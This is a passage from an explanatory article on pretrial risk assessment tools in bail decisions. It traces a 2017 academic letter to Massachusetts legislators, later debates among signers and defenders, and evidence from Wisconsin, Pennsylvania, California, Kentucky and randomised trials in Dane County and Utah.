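Those groups had put a lot of pressure on the legislature. The Bail Fund and 21 other organisations sent every member of the House a joint letter asking them not to change bail law. The fund separately argued that risk assessment means judging people by the groups they belong to, and that factors such as mental illness, money and length of residence stand in for race and class. Better validation would not answer the first objection, so the fund's position was much harder than the open letter's.

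The fund used the letter in its appeal against Amendment 187, telling supporters that researchers from MIT and Harvard had "echoed our concerns" and giving them a link. That made the letter sound like a case against creating any tool, which it was not. But the appeal is clear evidence that the letter reached people lobbying the House within days of its publication, and it gave academic support to a campaign already under way.

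Legislators could also have heard the letter's main legal point from others. Another commenter under Brownsberger's post noticed that the Senate draft let judges consult the tool when setting conditions for public safety. The commenter argued that if only a separate hearing can establish danger, safety must not be part of a risk assessment. This argument, from a member of the public who had read the bill, is very close to the commission's later reasoning.

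The November letter therefore can't explain why the House left out the tool, and it probably doesn't explain why the House proposed a study. It was most likely to have made a difference in the conference committee, but the February letter was better timed for that. The two letters may well have made it easier for the conferees to drop the mandate, but the reason Brownsberger gives for dropping the whole road map would have been enough on its own.

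The letter's link to the commission's advice is even weaker. The body of the commission's report does not mention the letter. Its main argument is that defendants in Massachusetts mostly come to court, which the Bail Fund's volunteers had been arguing since 2017. The fund had opposed creating the commission because people with experience of the criminal courts would have no seat, but one of the fund's lawyers, Atara Rich-Shea, sat on it as the ACLU's appointee.

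### Since the commission

The Massachusetts Legislature placed the report on file on 2 January 2020. A year later Representative Markey of Dartmouth proposed a new 12-member task force on bail and pretrial treatment, but the bill died at the end of 2022, according to BillTrack50's *H1778* (2021).

Massachusetts was already using such tools elsewhere in the justice system. According to the Cyberlaw Clinic (2019), the ACLU told legislators in 2019 that public bodies including the juvenile probation system had "risk assessment instruments". In July 2023, the ACLU of Massachusetts was still asking for a commission on automated decisions. Its *Testimony in Support of a Commission on AI and Automated Decision Making* (2023) describes widespread government use of algorithms with no regulation or oversight.

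It is unclear whether the state's position on pretrial tools changed in 2025 or 2026. Bail itself was still in dispute in the 2025–26 session, when six members of the Massachusetts House proposed *Eliminating Cashless Bail*, an amendment that would cap the fee for officials who take bail at $80, twice the fee the commission reported in 2019. The commission's advice on risk assessment was not binding, and it was based on the tools then available and on court appearance figures that are now several years old.

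## What did Bavitz and his co-signers argue later, and what has the evidence shown?

The 2017 letter advised legislators who were about to order courts to use a risk assessment tool. Thirteen months later, Bavitz and four co-authors, including fellow signer Kira Hessekiel, wrote *Assessing the Assessments* for the officials who have to carry out such an order (Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues, 2018). They studied four states that had adopted tools early or tried to. They neither endorsed nor rejected the tools "on philosophical grounds", a position close to the letter's.

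### Lessons from four states

Wisconsin courts used a risk assessment tool for years before anyone set rules for it. Judges and court officials began piloting risk assessment at sentencing in 2006, and La Crosse County chose COMPAS, which its developer had intended for managing offenders in corrections. A judge there consulted it before sentencing a man named Loomis to six years in prison over a drive-by shooting. Loomis argued that this violated due process because the assessment relied on group traits, including gender. The formula was secret, so neither he nor the court could examine it.

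In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis because his COMPAS score was not the only basis for his sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to set a prison term and required a written warning with every score. The warning says that the formula is secret and that the score describes groups, not individuals. It also says that some studies question how the tool classifies minority offenders, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing. Bavitz and his co-signers wanted a state to deal with secrecy, racial bias and local validation before using a tool. Wisconsin's judges got a warning about these problems ten years after the pilot began, and still had to decide how much to discount the score.

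Pennsylvania developed its own tool, as the letter's signers preferred. A 2010 law assigned the work to the state's sentencing commission, which was still postponing a vote in 2018. Critics objected that the tool relied on facts a person cannot change, such as age and juvenile convictions, and that some of these correlate with race. Developing the tool in public exposed this dispute over proxy variables but did not settle it. The commission dropped its plan to use arrest data and returned to using convictions, but some community groups never heard about the change.

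California had nearly a dozen pretrial tools in use by 2017. In Santa Cruz County, judges agreed with 84 percent of one tool's recommendations to detain but only 47 percent of its recommendations to release. The draft of Senate Bill 10 that Bavitz and colleagues discussed would have kept education, employment and housing status out of such tools. They welcomed the bill's detail but warned that other proxies could remain and that judges could still override the results. The governor signed an amended version in August 2018 that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment statewide. It never took effect, because the bail industry forced a referendum and voters rejected the law in November 2020.

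From these cases Bavitz and colleagues drew four tests for an official choosing a tool: accuracy, fairness, interpretability and operability.

The accuracy test adds a comparison with human judgment, which the letter had not proposed. Under the test, a tool should predict at least as well as any alternative without an algorithm, such as a structured assessment by an expert. The test still doesn't compare tools with the hurried bail decisions judges actually make.

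The paper is clearer about fairness than the letter was. It tells officials to choose a definition of fairness first, because satisfying every definition at once can be mathematically impossible. It leaves to public debate the hard question of whether the state should keep a tool that is as biased as the old system if fewer people go to jail.

Interpretability means that defendants can see their scores and the facts behind them, so they can correct an error or explain why the score is wrong in their case. The judge also needs to know exactly what the tool predicts and over what period, since a five-year forecast is of little use for a release that may last months. Operability means that staff can run the tool reliably. Some tools involve hundreds of questions, and "do you use drugs?" may get a different answer from "are you using drugs at the moment?" The tests can conflict, because a tool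 that uses more facts may be more accurate but harder to run and explain.

Bavitz and colleagues call transparency necessary for all of this, but not sufficient. They want it to cover the formula, the agencies that buy the tools, and the data generated by using them. Their best evidence that an open formula is not enough comes from Kentucky.

### How Kentucky's judges used the scores

In 2011 Kentucky passed a broad criminal justice law that required risk assessment in pretrial decisions. Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, compared decisions before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The share of defendants released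 with or without bail rose by only about 4 points, presumably because many of those spared bail would have paid it. Stevenson also warned that more releases can mean more missed court dates, according to WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019).

Her most surprising result was that black and white defendants gained about equally within each county, but white defendants gained more across the state as a whole. A hypothetical example with two counties shows how both can be true.

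| | County 1 | County 2 | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in release rate | 10 points | 2 points | |
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Extra white defendants released | 90 | 10 | 100 (7.1%) |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Extra black defendants released | 10 | 10 | 20 (3.3%) |

Each judge in this example treats the two groups the same. The gap appears because the judges who respond most to the tool work where most defendants are white. Stevenson found that pattern in Kentucky. The 2011 law changed many things at once, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the whole shift.

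The letter had asked for regular tests of a tool's error rates by race, but those tests would have missed this gap because it came from how judges responded to the scores. Other requests in the letter were more relevant to Kentucky, particularly training for judges, a common framework for interpreting scores, and records that auditors could study. Starting in 2017, Kentucky went further and took the decision away from judges in some cases, requiring release without money bail for people with low or moderate scores who faced low-level charges.

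Judges may also use scores in one direction only, as the Santa Cruz figures suggest. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a researcher interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Interviews can't establish how often this happens. The signers had feared that judges would defer too much to scores, but the evidence from Kentucky and these interviews suggests that some judges use them when it suits them.

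### More study, or other reforms

Bavitz continued to call for study, testifying on 1 October 2019 in favour of two Massachusetts bills, H.2701 and S.1876, to create a commission on automated decisions throughout state government. Bavitz (2019) called the commission an "important — indeed, necessary — step" towards protecting due process in *MA Legislature Considers Proposals to Study Use of Algorithms in Government*. He said the commission should examine vendors' claims of trade secrecy, but warned that those claims could also obstruct its work. Thirteen people joined his written submission, including Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish, who had signed the 2017 letter with him. The legislature does not seem to have acted on the proposal, since the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts was asking for such a commission again in July 2023.

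Some of the other signers had by then given up on pretrial tools. In the summer of 2019, Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Colin Doyle wrote a statement on the tools' technical flaws, which the Berkman Klein Center publicised in July with 27 signers. Barabas, Dinakar, Joichi Ito and Jonathan Zittrain had also signed the 2017 letter. Bavitz is not among the 18 people who signed the version sent to an Illinois court commission on 30 June, but that is not evidence of his views.

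The 2017 letter treated bias, vague categories and poor data as problems for a state to work on before using a tool. The later statement says that the technical problems "cannot be resolved" and recommends "turning to other reforms".

The signers make three main objections, which are not equally strong. One concerns violence, which is rare before trial. In the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, 92 percent of the people flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent crime, compared with 98 percent of those without the flag. The signers argue that the most accurate forecast would therefore be that nobody will be violent, and that tools become less accurate by flagging anyone.

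This dispute is about values. A flagged defendant has an 8 percent chance of such an arrest, so by the rule set out earlier for drawing the high-risk line, the flag makes sense only if missing a violent crime is at least 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. People can reasonably disagree about that. The researchers' stronger argument is that a judge who sees the flag may think the chance is far above 8 percent.

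They also argue that estimates for individuals are so uncertain, with ranges such as 20 to 60 percent, that everyone's ranges overlap and no tool can tell people apart. That goes too far, because by their own figures, flagged defendants as a group were four times as likely as the others to be arrested for violence.

The objection to the data is the most serious. Black Americans were 83 percent more likely than white Americans to be arrested for marijuana at age 22, and 235 percent more likely at 27, although both groups used it at similar rates. In the Illinois version of the statement, the signers wrote that no technical fix exists for distortions like this. The argument is strong against tools that forecast arrests but much weaker against a tool that forecasts only missed hearings, the only kind a Massachusetts judge could lawfully use to set the amount of bail.

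In July 2018, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 118 other groups, including the Massachusetts Bail Fund, had already taken a similar position, urging courts to reduce detention without these tools. They also proposed a rule, absent from the 2017 letter, for courts that used a tool anyway. If an independent audit did not show a measurable fall in the number of people detained, the court should stop using the tool until it was recalibrated.

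### The defenders' replies

Two days after Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle made their case in the New York Times, a psychologist, a law professor and a computer scientist replied in *Risk Assessment Tools Are Not A Failed 'Minority Report'*. Desmarais, Garrett and Rudin (2019) pointed out that the formulas for most pretrial tools are public and that many tools, including the Public Safety Assessment, score flight and danger separately. They argued that tools are meant to rank people by risk, which they can do even when the exact percentages are uncertain. They added that judges already rely on criminal records and can see a defendant's race.

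Their answer on arrest data is less convincing. They wrote that most tools do not rely on arrest records, and the Public Safety Assessment does count past convictions rather than past arrests. But it predicts new arrests. They treated that as a flaw in how researchers test the tools, yet developers also use such outcomes to choose which facts to include and how much weight to give each one.

Bavitz and his co-signers were right that abandoning the tools does not improve judges' own decisions. Slobogin (2023) goes further in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, proposing that a court could normally detain a defendant only if a validated tool rated the person high risk. Only extremely persuasive evidence could overturn the result. The tool would need training on local data and regular re-evaluation, much as the letter had asked. In Cook County, Illinois, fewer than 10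 percent of defendants were in the high-risk group, so many fewer people would wait in jail under this proposal.

Slobogin also cites a study of 2,298 people arrested in San Francisco. The Public Safety Assessment recommended detention for 17 percent of black, 24 percent of white and 9 percent of Hispanic arrestees. Judges detained 65, 58 and 52 percent, respectively. These large differences suggest that a binding tool would have reduced both detention and the racial gap, but they don't show what the detained people would have done if released.

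He uses Kentucky to argue that a tool achieves little while judges can ignore it. He makes two errors, though neither undermines the argument. He reports Stevenson's rise of about 4 points in releases as a reduction, and he says she studied the Public Safety Assessment, which Kentucky introduced only in 2013, two years after the law. A harder problem is that if the score normally decides the case, whoever draws the line between medium and high risk decides who goes to jail, and the signers had insisted that drawing this line is a policy choice. In Massachusetts, the proposal would also conflict with the rule that prosecutors must prove dangerousness at a separate hearing.

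Some defenders of the tools want rules for judges but don't go as far as Slobogin. Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote the 2019 reply, and John Monahan argue in *Judging Risk* that the tools won't reduce mass incarceration unless lawmakers and courts regulate how judges use them. The letter's signers agree with them on this point.

### What randomised trials found

Most of the evidence in this dispute came from places that changed several policies at once. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by 43.9 percent between December 2015 and December 2018, after the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment and nearly ended cash bail. But the population was already falling before those changes, as a critic told WisContext, and Philadelphia cut its jail population by more than 30 percent without a risk assessment tool.

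A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem. For 30 months from 2017, researchers from Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab arranged for the court to see the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others. Whether the court saw it depended on the case number, which a court employee assigned in sequence, so the two groups were comparable.

In Eddie Armstrong's case, the court saw the scores. He had spent 11 days in jail before his hearing in May 2018. He scored three out of six for new crime and four out of six for failure to appear, and the tool recommended release on a signed promise to return. The court commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation. Armstrong came to his next hearing but missed one in October because he thought it was in the afternoon. He arrived later that day, and the court dropped its plan to issue an arrest warrant.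 Whether the missed hearing counts as a failure to appear depends on how the court records honest mistakes.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, found that the scores had little overall effect on the court's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in the later analysis *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, counted a decision as accurate if the court set cash bail for someone who would otherwise have missed court or been arrested again, or did not set it for someone who would have done neither. By that measure, seeing the scores did not significantly improve the court's accuracy, and following the tool alone would have made it worse. That counts against Slobogin's proposal, at least in this county.

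The result may also depend on who the judges were. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with various biases and measure how much the estimated effect on decisions changes. A state can't assume that its judges will respond as Dane County's did, which supports the letter's request for local study.

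A larger trial in four Utah counties produced a clearer change. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases in which judges were randomly assigned to see the Public Safety Assessment or not. Judges released 23.6 percent of defendants without requiring cash bail when they saw the assessment, compared with 18.3 percent when they did not. About 17 percent of defendants were arrested or cited for a new offence within two years with the assessment and 16 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

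Even when judges saw the tool's results, they still set cash bail for about 72 percent of the people it recommended for release. This finding does not support the signers' fear that judges would defer too much to the tool.

Utah's judges also made these decisions from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. A score probably adds more in that setting than in a courtroom where both sides speak, so Dane County may be the better guide for Massachusetts.

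Imai and colleagues also identify a limit that applies to every tool in this dispute. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene. Daniel, the 22-year-old in the earlier example, has a 25 percent chance of missing court if the judge releases him without conditions. The judge also needs to know what effect $500 bail would have, which the score does not measure. Daniel might come to court with or without bail, or miss it either way. Bail might be what brings him back, or he might lose his job during a week in jail and become less likely to come.

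To judge whether the scores had helped in Utah, the researchers had to assign values to the burden of cash bail, the harm of a crime that happens despite bail, and the regret over a decision that proves wrong. The heavier the burden they assigned to bail, the more often decisions made with the scores rated better than those made without them, because judges who saw the scores set bail less often. With other values, the ranking could change or could not be determined from the data. This strongly supports the letter's claim that risk labels are a policy choice, and it means that judging whether a tool works at all also involves a policy choice.

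It also makes the signers' request for research-based guidance on release conditions look more important. For Daniel, that research would have to show whether a text message works as well as bail.
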